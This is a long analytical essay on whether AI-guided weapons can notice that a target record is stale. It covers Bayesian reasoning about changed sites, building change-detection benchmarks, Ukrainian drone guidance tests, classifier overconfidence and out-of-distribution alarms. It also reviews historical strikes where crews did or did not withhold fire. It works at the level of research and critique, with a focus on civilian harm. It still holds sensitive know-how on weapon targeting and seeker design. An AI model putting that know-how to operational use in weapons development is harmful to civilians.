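The top line is the chance of observing *x* if the record no longer holds, and the bottom line is the chance if it still does. When *L* is 10, the observation is ten times as likely at a changed site as at an unchanged one. Multiplying the earlier odds of a change by *L* gives the new odds. A weapon with an abort condition would stop or ask a person once *L* passed some threshold. Planners would set that threshold by weighing a missed change against a false abort.

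Suppose again that a seven-year-old record has a 6.8% chance of being stale, and that a quarter of the seeker's image differs from a stored picture taken in the same season. If a difference this large occurs at 50% of changed sites and 5% of unchanged ones, *L* is 10 and the chance that the record is stale rises to 42%. If the stored picture is instead from summer and the weapon arrives in winter, bare trees and snow might make a difference this large occur at 65% of changed sites and 60% of unchanged ones. *L* is then only 1.08, and the same measured difference raises the chance from 6.8% to just 7.3%.

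Light causes similar trouble because shadows move during the day and disappear at night or under high cloud. Irani and Christ found that when a shadow moves from one side of an object to the other, the best match between two pictures is likely to move too. Viewing angle can be worse, because a wall visible from the south is hidden from the north, and tall buildings lean differently across the picture. The software that Irani and Christ describe had to align two images very closely before comparing them, since even a small geometric mismatch produced a large false change. *ChangeDINO* (Cheng and Hsu, 2025), which presents a newer program for detecting changes to buildings, still lists varying light and slanted views among the difficulties, along with a shortage of labelled examples.

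Battle damage is the hardest of these to handle, because it is common where weapons are in use. When one missile arrives minutes after another, there may be smoke, craters and a missing roof at the target. Nearly everything in the image has changed, but the garrison may still be there. A threshold low enough to stop this attack will also make the weapon abort against many valid targets after the first strike. If designers train the software to ignore damage and smoke, it may miss a real change hidden by them.

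There is another difficulty, which comes from the vagueness of H₁. The record describes one state of affairs, but it can become false in many ways, and each looks different. Let *k* stand for a kind of change, such as demolition or conversion to a school, and let *w*ₖ be the share of changed sites at which it has happened. Then

P(*x* | H₁) = Σ *w*ₖ P(*x* | *k*).

Someone has to list the kinds of change that matter and estimate how each would look to the weapon's sensors. If the list contains only demolition and new construction, a sports field added to an existing yard will barely raise the overall estimate that the target has changed, however clearly the camera shows it. A general alarm for any difference needs no list, but it gives snow as much weight as a new playground.

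Finally, some changes may leave no visible trace. If a barracks and a clinic look the same from the air, *x* is equally likely under both hypotheses, so *L* is 1 and the odds do not change. A sharper camera or a better classifier cannot help, because the image contains no difference to detect.

### Buildings that change, and buildings that change their use

Programs that compare overhead pictures have become good at finding new or altered structures. *FSG-Net* (2025) reports an F1 score of about 91% on LEVIR-CD, a collection of image pairs for testing the detection of building changes. F1 combines the share of reported changes that are real with the share of real changes that the program finds.

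A harder version of the task is semantic change detection, in which the program also has to label what was there before and after. The best method in *Foundation Model-Driven Semantic Change Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery* (2026) reaches 88.7% overall accuracy on a benchmark called SECOND. But most ground doesn't change between two pictures, and overall accuracy includes the ground correctly marked as unchanged. On a score that concentrates on the changed areas and their labels, the same method gets 66.4%. On another benchmark, LandsatSCD, the two figures are 96.8% and 90.9%, so performance depends a good deal on the pictures.

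These results are little evidence that a program could detect that a barracks has become a clinic. If the labels describe what covers the ground, both are labelled as buildings and the correct answer is "no change", so a program could get a perfect score without detecting any change in how buildings are used.

Researchers who map the functions of buildings face the same problem. In *GBA-UBF*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2025) assigned one of five functions to nearly four million buildings in southern China. They write that land use is much harder to map than land cover because categories are ambiguous, uses change and many buildings have several uses at once. They add that classification from an image's colours alone "quickly reaches the information ceiling of imagery". They therefore took the functions from entries in Baidu Maps, a Chinese map service, giving more weight to entries close to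 the building, and checked some of the results in the field. The dataset scores 0.58 on their main measure of quality, but this compares the labels with the distribution of map entries and doesn't measure how well anyone could recognise a school from above.

*AgenticCity-Bench* (2026), a newer city dataset, includes education and healthcare among its building functions. Like the earlier dataset, it takes these functions from a map, a snapshot of the volunteer-made OpenStreetMap, and assigns none to a building if the map gives none. In both datasets, a change of use will appear only after somebody has updated the map, and a seeker can't tell from a building's roof what function the map lists.

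These studies don't test whether a program can detect that an existing building's use has changed. Such a test would need before-and-after pictures of many buildings, with reliable dates for each change. It would also need plenty of examples of buildings that were repainted, fenced or repaired without changing use, or the program might learn to treat any building work as a sign that a building had become a school.

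### What could show that a building is a school

A target's function is sometimes visible. Satellite pictures of the Minab school show entrances, blue and pink walls and a sports field, which are useful for testing what the illustrative seeker could add on its final approach.

The sports field is the easiest feature to detect at 2 km because of its size. Its painted lines are much narrower than a pixel, so the camera might record only a slightly brighter patch of ground. Even a clear view of the field wouldn't prove that the barracks had become a school, because some working barracks have sports fields too. If half of barracks converted to schools have a visible sports field and a fifth of occupied barracks do, *L* is 2.5, and the 6.8% chance of a stale record rises to about 15%. The analyst in the earlier example reached 59% by combining the field with a new fence and separate entrances,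 a combination that is rarer at a working barracks.

How well a sensor can see the entrances and walls depends more on the direction of approach. An opening 3 m wide spans five or six pixels at 2 km, but a building or tree may hide it. Colour on a wall is hard to see from straight above, and an infrared camera records heat, not colour. DSMAC would have reduced pink, blue and grey to black or white.

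The software also has to include the feature in its comparison. A seeker programmed to find only the outline of the barracks can find it, fix its aimpoint and continue toward the target, even though the playground occupies 36 pixels in the corner of every frame. If the planners had programmed it to check for a playground, the same image could have triggered an abort.

Such systems exist outside the military. Giga, a project of the UN agencies UNICEF and ITU, aims to connect every school to the internet, so it first has to find them all. In *Signal from Space*, Elmimouni, Farkas and colleagues (2026) adapt existing object detectors to find schools and mobile phone towers in satellite pictures of a new region, using few labelled examples from it. They report strong performance in Lesotho. *Large-scale School Mapping using Weakly Supervised Deep Learning for Universal School Connectivity* (2024),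 a study funded by Giga, and *Label-Efficient School Detection from Aerial Imagery via Weakly Supervised Pretraining and Fine-Tuning* (2026) also describe methods for finding schools.

This work shows that schools often have a recognisable appearance, which is evidence against the claim that a building's function is never visible. How well the method would transfer to targeting is less certain. A detector trained mostly on purpose-built schools could fail to recognise a school in a former military building, which is the case that matters here. It might also need new examples for each country, and it would not detect clinics or shelters unless someone had trained it to. However, analysts could use a school detector before any weapon is in flight, by running it on every building on a target list days before an attack and looking closely at any it flags.

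It is harder to tell whether a building is occupied than what it is used for. Roofs and walls hide people from ordinary cameras, so an empty yard seen during an eight-second approach is weak evidence that the building is empty. The first strikes at Minab, for example, came on a school-day morning, when many pupils could have been indoors.

By watching a building for longer, a loitering munition or surveillance drone might see children arrive, and its operator would then know what the building was for without seeing through the roof. Heat can also reveal recent use. According to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, the thermal camera on Skydio's X10D reconnaissance drone helps operators tell whether a vehicle has recently been active or has been abandoned. A warm building could similarly suggest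 that people are using it, but the heat wouldn't show whether they were soldiers or patients.

The purpose of an activity is even harder for software to determine. In 2017, Boulanin and Verbruggen noted that computer vision could identify a person walking but could not determine why the person was walking. Robotic sentry guns could recognise a human being but could not distinguish a soldier from a civilian. Vision software has improved greatly since then and may now interpret scenes much better, but it still needs something in the image that distinguishes one explanation from another.

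### What drones in Ukraine do

The war in Ukraine gives the best public picture of how recognition software works on cheap weapons. CSIS's report, based on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, covers the period up to about the end of 2024. By then, the range at which software could recognise a target had grown from 300 m to an average of 1 km in combat, and to as much as 2 km in the best conditions. At 20 m/s, a weapon that recognises its target at 1 km has 50 seconds of flight left, compared with 15 seconds at 300 m.

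Recognition here means identifying a type of object. One Ukrainian system, ZIR, distinguishes infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery and tanks, among others. A programmer could make the weapon abort if the order describes a tank but the software identifies a minivan. The software would be less useful if the order described a minivan carrying soldiers and the minivan now carried a family.

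CSIS writes that the AI on board these drones was still limited to basic recognition and tracking. With VGI-9, a widely used targeting system, the pilot flies the drone to the area, looks for the target on a video feed and confirms it by eye before switching on the lock. The software then steers the drone to the selected point. If the radio link survives, the pilot can still make small corrections, for example towards a weaker part of a tank.

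The person therefore judges the target, and the software then keeps the drone pointed at it. This division helps when jamming cuts the link during the final approach, and CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of attacks from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. But the person's judgement applies to the target as it was when the drone locked on. If a civilian climbs onto the vehicle ten seconds later, the tracking software is still working as designed when it follows the vehicle to impact.

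The pilot's view at the moment of the lock may also be poor. CSIS found that many drones used low-resolution analogue video because it was cheap and reliable, and that pilots had to cope with delays of two to three seconds. A drone at 20 m/s covers 40 to 60 m in that time. Fog, rain, darkness and dense city streets make recognition harder for both software and people. Both armies also used decoys such as inflatable tanks. CSIS reports that AI can help expose decoys and camouflage, but that developers had to keep retraining their models as the enemy changed its methods.

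More recent evidence comes from drone tests that Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1, a government-backed defence technology cluster, announced in September 2026. The ministry's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* describes them as the country's first large test of automatic guidance under a single scenario. Seven companies took part. Each drone had to fly 2 km, detect and lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 m away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six companies passed by hitting the vehicle in at least two of three attempts, and the ministry recommended their products for purchase.

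The pass mark is fairly lenient. If a drone hits with probability *p* on each attempt, it passes with probability *p*²(3 − 2*p*). A drone that hits half the time passes in 50% of cases, and one that hits 70% of the time passes in 78%. The results show that several companies can now do this reasonably well, but three attempts each are too few to establish a precise hit rate.

The tests show even less about a changed target. Every reported result is a hit or a miss on a vehicle that was supposed to be there. Neither the ministry nor LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tests, mentions a score for rejecting a wrong target. A drone that locked on to the first moving vehicle it found, armoured or not, could have passed if the armoured vehicle was the only one on the range. To measure whether drones reject wrong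 targets, the testers would have to include runs in which a civilian van had replaced the target, or the target had driven off and another vehicle had taken its place, and count how often the drone did not attack.

The ministry was testing guidance, and it emphasises that a human still decides to carry out each strike. Relying on that decision is reasonable if the person has a clear view and the scene stays the same after the lock. Changes after the lock matter more as such drones spread. The ministry says that successful strikes with AI guidance have increased tenfold since the start of 2026, and LB.ua reports that more than 200 Ukrainian companies now make AI drones. A drone that locks on from 500 m at 20 m/s flies for another 25 seconds. If jamming has cut the link and a bus stops beside the vehicle during that time, only the software can respond, and the published scores don't show whether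 it would.

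## When a classifier does not know that it is wrong

If a bus replaces the armoured vehicle a drone is flying towards, the drone's recognition program will probably still produce a label and a score, such as "armoured vehicle, 94%". A designer could make the drone abort whenever this score is low, but that helps only if the score drops when the program is wrong. In published tests, the score often stays high.

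### How an image becomes a score

A typical classifier is a neural network that works in stages. The early layers turn the pixels into a list of numbers, called features, that capture shapes and textures. The last layer combines the features into one raw score, called a logit, for each category in a fixed list. A formula called softmax then converts the logits *z* into percentages:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ).

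Suppose a classifier's list contains only tanks, trucks and minivans, and an image gets logits of 4, 1 and 0. Softmax turns these into 93.6% for tank, 4.7% for truck and 1.7% for minivan. A picture of a haystack then gets −2, −5 and −6. Every logit is six points lower, which suggests that the haystack fits all three categories poorly, but the percentages are the same because softmax depends only on the differences between the logits.

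The classifier's percentages for "tank", "truck" and "minivan" have to add up to 100, so it can't assign any to "none of these". A score of 94% for "tank" therefore means that "tank" fits much better than the other two labels, not that the image resembles the tanks in the training data.

Training doesn't solve the problem, because it rewards only features that separate the listed categories from one another. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program trained on cats and dogs, which may confidently label an aeroplane as one or the other if the aeroplane has a feature that distinguishes cats from dogs. Similarly, if a classifier learned to tell tanks from minivans by their long barrels, it might give a lorry carrying a long pipe a high score as a tank.

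### The Air Force's missile detector

A classifier is well calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that it correctly labels about 90 of every 100 images it scores at 90%. Developers usually check this on images they held back from training. Those images come from the same source as the training images, so a classifier that is well calibrated on them may be poorly calibrated on other kinds of images.

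In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, disclosed that an experimental Air Force program for recognising missiles had overestimated its own accuracy. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported his account. The program first received data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an angle. It then received data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time".

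An abort rule that stopped every attack scoring below 80% would have let most of these mistakes through. Anyone who trusted the scores would have expected one error in ten, but the actual rate was about three in four.

Air Force Times later described the 25% as accuracy in real conditions, but Simpson was talking about a test. He didn't say how many images or which categories the test used. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the result doesn't show which change lowered the accuracy. It is good evidence that a large gap between confidence and accuracy can occur, but only weak evidence of how large the gap usually is.

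Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. More varied data would probably have helped, but Defense One notes that it is hard to get. Carmakers can photograph pedestrians from every side, whereas an air force may have many overhead images of a foreign missile and almost none from other angles. Developers therefore often train on artificial images, which adds another difference between training and use.

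### Three ways for the data to change

Researchers distinguish kinds of distribution shift by which part of the relationship between an image *x* and its correct label *y* has changed.

In covariate shift, the images change but the correct label for any given image doesn't. The Air Force's change of angle is an example, since a missile seen from above is still a missile. Snow, smoke and a new camera also cause covariate shift.

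In label shift, each category looks the same as before but becomes more or less common. Suppose a program labels 90% of military trucks and 10% of civilian trucks as military. On a road where half the trucks are military, its "military" label is right 90% of the time. The army then withdraws, and only 50 of every 1,000 trucks are military. The program labels 45 of those correctly, but it also labels 95 civilian trucks as military, so the label is now right only 32% of the time, even though no single image looks unusual.

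Concept shift occurs when the correct label for the same image changes. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, write that new uniforms and new legal definitions can make a military classifier out of date. For example, after an army replaces its uniform, the people wearing the old jackets may be civilians who bought them. Similarly, a barracks may become a clinic without any change to its walls or yard.

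An alarm that examines one image at a time could in principle detect covariate shift. It can't detect the other two, because each image looks normal on its own. Semantic shift occurs when something outside the list of categories appears, like the bus in front of a program trained to recognize only military vehicles. Most published alarms and benchmarks deal with this kind.

### What the Maven figures show

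Accuracy figures for targeting software in military use are rare. Air Force Times reports that Maven, the Pentagon's targeting platform, identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. It attributes the figures to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. The analysts worked with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, according to *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*.

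OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes how the corps used such software in a 2020 exercise. The program scanned satellite images, proposed a decommissioned tank as a target and prompted soldiers to confirm it. At 60% accuracy, soldiers would need to correct two in five identifications at that step, and more than two in three in bad conditions.

The figures are old for this field, and newer ones don't seem to be public. They also don't show how Maven's confidence changed when its accuracy fell. If its confidence also fell to 30% in fog, an abort condition could send nearly all the foggy images to a person. If it stayed at 90%, the program would have the same fault as the Air Force's missile detector. The articles include no figure for analysts in bad weather, so it is unclear whether people do any better.

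### Ways to flag an unfamiliar image

Engineers have tried to give the classifier an alarm that goes off when an image is unlike the training data. A common measure of such an alarm is AUROC, the chance that the alarm ranks a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one. A perfect alarm scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

The simplest alarm flags an image when the classifier's highest softmax percentage is below a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed this as a baseline in 2016, and Li and colleagues write that it still competes with much more elaborate methods. However, when Li and colleagues tested 14 image models with thresholds that let 95% of familiar images pass, on average more than 60% of unfamiliar images passed too. Methods that use the raw logits did no better.

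Score thresholds also flag the wrong images. A photograph containing two kinds of object that the classifier was trained to recognize gets a low score because both labels are reasonable. When Li and colleagues used the score to separate such photographs from images of unknown objects, the AUROC was only about 0.6. A weapon that relies on such a threshold could abort because a tank and a truck of familiar types stand side by side, then attack a kind of object that was not in its training data.

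A second method uses distance instead of the score. It calculates how far the new image's features are from those of the training images, or from the average for each category, and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold. This fails when the network has not learned the features that would distinguish the new object. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, so their features largely overlapped, and a distance method reached an AUROC of 0.537.

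Ensembles rely on disagreement. Several networks, trained separately, receive the same image, and the output is their average percentages together with a measure of how much they differ:

total uncertainty = average uncertainty of the single networks + disagreement between them.

The first term rises when the image is ambiguous, as with a blurred vehicle that could be a tank or a truck. The second term rises when the training data leave the answer open and the networks disagree. But networks trained on the same images may all learn the same misleading feature and agree on the wrong label. Li and colleagues add that more training data makes the networks' predictions more similar even on inputs that none of them has seen, so disagreement falls even though the unfamiliar objects are no more familiar.

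Conformal tests take any of these measures of strangeness and control the rate of false alarms. Developers set aside *n* familiar images and calculate the strangeness of each. For a new image with strangeness *s*, the test returns

*p* = (1 + number of set-aside images at least as strange as *s*) / (*n* + 1).

If only 4 of 999 set-aside images are at least as strange as a new image, its *p* is 0.5%. A rule that flags every image with a *p* of 1% or less will flag at most about 1% of familiar images in the long run. This limit holds only while new images come from the same source as the set-aside ones, so the first snowfall can break it. It also applies only to false alarms, not to missed changes. If the familiar images show cats and the measure of strangeness can't separate dogs from cats, the rule will miss nearly all the dogs while still flagging at most about 1% of the cats.

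Developers can also train the classifier with an extra category for "anything else". Li and colleagues tried this with a network that had to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. The network then rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which resemble neither cups nor skyscrapers.

### Tests on radar and overhead images

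Most of those experiments used everyday photographs. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a test much closer to targeting, using radar images of ten types of military vehicle. The researchers, from US Navy and Air Force laboratories and a contractor, trained 50 copies of a network on simulated images with heavy noise added, then examined four in detail. Their alarm used distance in feature space, with a threshold meant to flag 1% of images like those in training.

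| Images | Correctly classified | Flagged as unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise, as in training | 94–96% | 1.3–1.6% |
| Simulated, without noise | 91–99% | 48–92% |
| Real radar, similar angle | 69–87% | 16–32% |
| Real radar, much steeper angle | 26–81% | 82–96% |

On the clean simulated images, the four networks were nearly always right, yet the alarm went off for about half to nine-tenths of the images, depending on the network. On real images from a similar angle, the networks made many more mistakes and the alarm went off less often. Rainey and colleagues conclude that this kind of detection can't substitute for measuring whether the classifier is working.

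The most accurate network misclassified 172 of 1,345 real images taken from a similar angle. The alarm flagged 96 of those errors and missed the other 76. It also flagged 336 images that the network had classified correctly. The network was wrong on 22% of flagged images and 8% of unflagged ones, so the alarm was of some use. But if a weapon had aborted whenever the alarm went off, it would have rejected more than three correct identifications for every error it caught.

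At the steeper angle, the alarm flagged most images, so it would probably have given some warning in a case like the Air Force's. But how often it went off didn't indicate how inaccurate a network was. It flagged 88% of images for a network that was right about 26% of the time, and 96% for one that was right about 81% of the time. This part of the test used only 114 images of two vehicle types, and the whole study covers one network design and reports one kind of alarm.

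The 50 copies differed only in their random starting values, yet their average accuracy at the steeper angle ranged from 10.5% to 95.6%. Networks with such different results must often have classified the same image differently. An ensemble might have detected these disagreements when the distance alarm couldn't distinguish a good network from a bad one, but Rainey and colleagues don't report testing an ensemble.

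Xiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test of how well detectors flag unfamiliar categories in optical and infrared images taken from above. Their dataset, *OpenEarthSensing*, has 157,674 images in 189 categories. They trained models on colour satellite pictures of 94 categories and used the other 95 as unfamiliar inputs. The detectors' performance fell by about 20–30% on average when the new pictures came from a different height, angle, resolution or time, and by about 30–40% when the type of sensor changed, for instance from colour to infrared.

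Xiang and colleagues found that the detectors often mistook familiar categories for unfamiliar ones under these conditions. In a weapon, this error would cause false aborts, with more of them in winter, at night or after a change of camera. Simple score thresholds did about as well as any other method, and no method did well in every setting.

### Why no alarm works for everything

Better engineering may improve these numbers, but there is a mathematical limit. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues proved that if familiar and unfamiliar inputs may take any form, no method that trains only on familiar examples will in every case get ever closer to the best achievable error rate as the number of examples grows.

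The main reason is overlap. Let *f*(*x*) be how common an image is among familiar inputs and *g*(*x*) how common it is among unfamiliar ones, and let *a* be the share of unfamiliar inputs in use. If both kinds of mistake are equally costly, the alarm should go off when

*a* × *g*(*x*) > (1 − *a*) × *f*(*x*).

The training data show *f* but not *g* or *a*. Suppose a blurry outline makes up 2% of familiar images, and a tenth of the inputs in use are unfamiliar. If the outline also makes up 1% of the unfamiliar inputs, the left side is 0.1% and the right side is 1.8%, so the alarm should stay off. If it makes up 50% of them, the left side is 5% and the alarm should go off. The training set is the same in both cases, so any method that relies on it will give the same result in both and be wrong in one.

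Fang and colleagues show that detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. They also prove that it is learnable in some cases, such as when unfamiliar images clearly differ from the training images in both content and style. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), an extended version of the work, reaches similar conclusions when success is measured by how well the alarm ranks images.

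A good result against one set of unfamiliar inputs doesn't show that an alarm will work against all others, though it may still work on a particular battlefield. A manufacturer who claims that a weapon detects "anything unusual" needs to specify which kinds of unusual things it detects, and a buyer should ask for tests on each.

Those kinds are harder to specify when an enemy chooses some of the unfamiliar inputs. A good decoy looks like a familiar target, so it gets a high score and sets off no alarm. Camouflage makes a real target look like familiar background. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets because they are camouflaged. The enemy is deliberately increasing the overlap in the formula. Drone developers in Ukraine have had to retrain their systems on known tricks, but this again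 covers only the tricks somebody has seen.

### A familiar building with a false record

All of these alarms compare an image with training data, and none takes the target record as an input. If two weapons approach the same school, one with a record that correctly lists it as a school and the other with a record that lists it as a barracks, the alarm gives the same output for both because the image is the same.

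Researchers usually test alarms on unfamiliar inputs that look different from the familiar ones. *GEPC* (2026), for instance, includes a radar test in which patches of empty sea are familiar and patches with a ship are not. But a school in a town, like the clinic in the earlier example, may look too ordinary to set off the alarm, and a model's overhead training images may include more schools than barracks. The classifier may be perfectly calibrated and correctly label the school "building" with a score of 99%, even though the weapon is about to hit children.

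An alarm could even be evidence that the record is still true. Suppose schools are common in the training data and barracks are rare, so that the alarm goes off for 1% of schools and 5% of working barracks. Take the seven-year-old record from the earlier examples, which has a 6.8% chance of being stale, and suppose that any barracks on the list that has changed is now a school. An alarm is then five times as likely if the record is still true, so it would lower the chance that the record is stale to 1.4%. Silence would raise that chance slightly, to 7.1%. A commander who treated the alarm as a sign that the record was stale would call off attacks on some working barracks and approve almost all of those on schools.

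Out-of-distribution detection is still worth having because it can warn that the classifier's labels may be unreliable. Such a warning would probably have made no difference in Minab. Matviyuk, who has no inside knowledge of the strike, thought it was "almost definitely" an attack on given coordinates.

### Could a vision-language model judge the context?

Newer models may avoid this problem. A vision-language model learns from pictures and text together, so planners could give it both the image and the record and ask whether they agree. Having the record as an input is an advantage over the alarms above. The model might also connect a painted yard, a separate gate and a missing watchtower, as the analyst in 2019 may have done, even if nobody had listed those features beforehand.

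Tests on overhead images have so far been narrower. Xiang and colleagues tested several versions of CLIP, an early model that matches pictures with short descriptions. A version with extra training on overhead images was much better at naming categories it had no labelled examples of. But methods that relied on a ready-made model tended to do poorly at detecting unfamiliar categories, and even the methods with further training did worse when the viewing conditions or the sensor changed.

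Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *RS-OOD*. They argue that existing detectors are poorly suited to overhead images, partly because labelled examples are scarce and the scenes mix objects of very different sizes. Their method uses a vision-language model built for these images, and they report that it beats earlier methods on several benchmarks with only a few labelled examples.

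Both studies test whether a model can tell if an image belongs to a known category, not whether it can tell what a building is used for or whether a written record of the building is still true. Current vision-language models are also far more capable than CLIP, so CLIP's weaknesses are poor evidence about what they could do. It is plausible that they can judge context, but nobody has publicly tested them on this task.

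A useful test would pair recent overhead images with target records, some accurate and some stale, and count how many stale records the model catches at a fixed rate of false aborts. The testers would need to repeat this in snow, in smoke and with other sensors, comparing the model's stated confidence with its accuracy each time. They should also include barracks and clinics that look identical from the air. For those, the model should report that it can't tell which is which from the image. A model that gave "barracks, 90%" for all of them would be badly calibrated where a planner most needs to send someone to look.

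## What aircrews notice, and when they withhold fire

When militaries have sent someone to look at a target, they have usually sent an aircrew. A pilot can notice something that no planner foresaw, such as a playground, without being programmed to check for it. The pilot can then understand what it means, ask about it by radio, wait for an answer and bring the weapons home.

In *Preparing USAF Operational Planners For The Ethical Fielding Of Tactical AI Technologies*, Hurley (2026), a US Air Force F-15 pilot, argues that people can draw on emotional, social and moral experience when something surprises them. His example is a mission commander who realises in the air that the plan has changed, decides that the risk is no longer acceptable and ends part of the mission. He writes that machine learning models have no awareness of anything beyond their training data. He also admits that crews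 can be overloaded, because a pilot may have to read several displays and follow several radio channels while flying the aircraft.

Hurley gives no figures on how often crews catch a mistake. The better evidence comes from particular attacks, most of which led to an official inquiry because people died.

### The Tornados that turned back from Libya

On the night of 20 March 2011, Royal Air Force Tornados left Marham in England to attack targets in Libya with Storm Shadow cruise missiles. They flew about 3,000 miles there and back, and returned with all their missiles because there were civilians in the target area.

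Somebody most probably told the crews about the civilians, since the official accounts suggest that the crews did not see them. In the UK Ministry of Defence's *Coalition operations in Libya to continue* (2011), Major General John Lorimer, a military spokesman, said that "we learned that there were civilians in the area" after the aircraft had taken off. Earlier that day, in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Updated* (2011), he had said that "further information came to light" as the Tornados moved into the area. He did not say in either statement who found the civilians or how, but his wording would be an odd way to describe something a pilot had seen from the cockpit. A crew can also launch a Storm Shadow from too far away to see the target.

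The crews still mattered because they could call off the attack late in the mission. The outward flight would take about three hours at 500 miles an hour, and a radio message could stop the attack at any point before launch. A British submarine fired Tomahawk missiles at other Libyan targets the same night, and a warning after launch would have been useful only if it could still reach the missiles. An uncrewed aircraft with a reliable radio link could have turned back just as the Tornados did.

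### Too little time, and then a second bomb

On 12 April 1999, a NATO aircraft was attacking a railway bridge over the Grdelica gorge in Serbia when a five-carriage passenger train drove onto it. Two guided bombs hit the train. At least ten people died, according to a committee that reviewed NATO's bombing campaign for the prosecutor of the ICTY, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Amnesty International's *NATO Intervention in Yugoslavia* reports at least 12 deaths.

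General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, explained the next day that the pilot had launched the first bomb from many miles away and was watching the bridge on a screen about five inches across. Clark said the pilot was concentrating on the aimpoint and noticed a flash of movement with less than a second to go, too late to steer the bomb away.

Ekkehard Wenz, a German who studied NATO's cockpit video, argued that the crew had much more time than the footage suggested. The ICTY committee replied that even on his estimate they probably had less than seven or eight seconds, in a fast aircraft and with several other things to do. In the earlier example of the stretcher, the operator and the drone together needed six seconds. An abort would have been impossible in the time Clark gave, but Wenz's estimate might just have allowed one if somebody had been watching for a train and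 the bomb could still have been steered somewhere harmless.

Simple software might have done better than a person here, because a train is a large moving object and a program can monitor the whole image while the pilot watches the crosshairs. The software would still have needed a rule to turn the weapon away when it detected the train.

The pilot had time to withhold the second bomb, and he knew that the first had hit a train. But the bridge was still standing and, in Clark's words, he "believed he still had to accomplish his mission". He circled back and aimed at the other end of the bridge. Smoke and cloud hid it, the train had slid forward, and the second bomb hit the train too. Clark called the bridge relatively long, but Wenz estimated its length at 50 m. Five ordinary passenger carriages are about 100 m long or more, so no point on the bridge can have been far from the train.

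This looks like plan continuation, the tendency to continue a plan after the circumstances that justified it have changed. The bridge was as much a military target as before, but injured passengers were now on or beside it. Clark didn't mention the pilot asking anyone whether to continue. The committee's members disagreed about whether the second attack was reckless, but all opposed a criminal investigation.

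### Seeing what one expects to see

Two days after Grdelica, NATO did call off an attack because of civilians, but only after most of the harm was done. Pilots over Djakovica in Kosovo had watched villages catch fire one after another and concluded that Yugoslav forces were burning them. At about 10:30, one pilot saw three dark green vehicles of the same shape near the newest fire and took them for troop carriers. An F-16 bombed the first vehicle at about 11:10, and other aircraft joined in over the next hour and a half. At about 12:40, somebody pointed out that Serb convoys weren't usually so large. At around 13:00, commanders apparently suspended the attacks until someone could verify the target.

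By then, some 70 to 75 people were dead or dying. Yugoslavia's foreign ministry said the convoy carried Albanian refugees, mostly women, children and old people. The ICTY committee wrote that the attack stopped as soon as the crews became aware of civilians, but in the committee's own timeline about 20 minutes passed between the first recorded doubt and the order to stop. An F-16 dropped three more bombs around the time somebody raised that doubt.

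The aircraft flew at 15,000 feet or higher to stay out of range of air defences. A person with normal eyesight can distinguish details about one-sixtieth of a degree apart, which is about 1.3 m on the ground when seen from directly above at 15,000 feet. A tractor 4 m long would span only about three such details, so the pilots had to rely on their expectations to interpret much of what they saw. NATO said that the vehicles looked military to the naked eye but like tractors on the cockpit video. A second crew member might have noticed the tractors during the attack, but most of the aircraft were F-16s carrying only a pilot, who had to fly and identify the target at the same time.

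In Kabul in August 2021, a US team had much longer. Janes reported that a strike cell based in Qatar followed Zamarai Ahmadi, an aid worker, as he drove around the city, and wrongly identified him as a potential threat. A Hellfire missile aimed at his car killed him, two other men and seven children. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, blamed "confirmation bias and communications breakdowns" during eight hours of aerial surveillance, according to The Intercept (2021). Confirmation bias is the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes. Said told reporters that an attack on US forces three days earlier had put the operators on high alert, which contributed to this bias (Stars and Stripes, 2021).

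Eight hours of watching should help if people weigh the evidence correctly, but it can make things worse if they don't. Suppose a team thinks there is a 5% chance that a driver is planning an attack, then watches him make ten stops, each as likely for an aid worker as for an attacker. The estimate should stay at 5%. If the team instead treats every stop as 1.5 times as likely for an attacker, the odds grow by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and the estimate rises to 75%. More hours of video would raise it further, even though the driver has done nothing suspicious.

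A child was visible on the video two minutes before the launch, but nobody in the strike cell noticed, CBS News reported. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* says Said confirmed that children "were seen" in the courtyard, which could mean that somebody did notice, but Said's own words were that the team "100% did not pick up on the child". In Dawn's *US watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike that killed 10*, he says the child was "100 per cent not obvious" unless one was looking for it. Two minutes would have been enough time to stop, so the problem was that the team was watching a suspected attacker and not looking for children.

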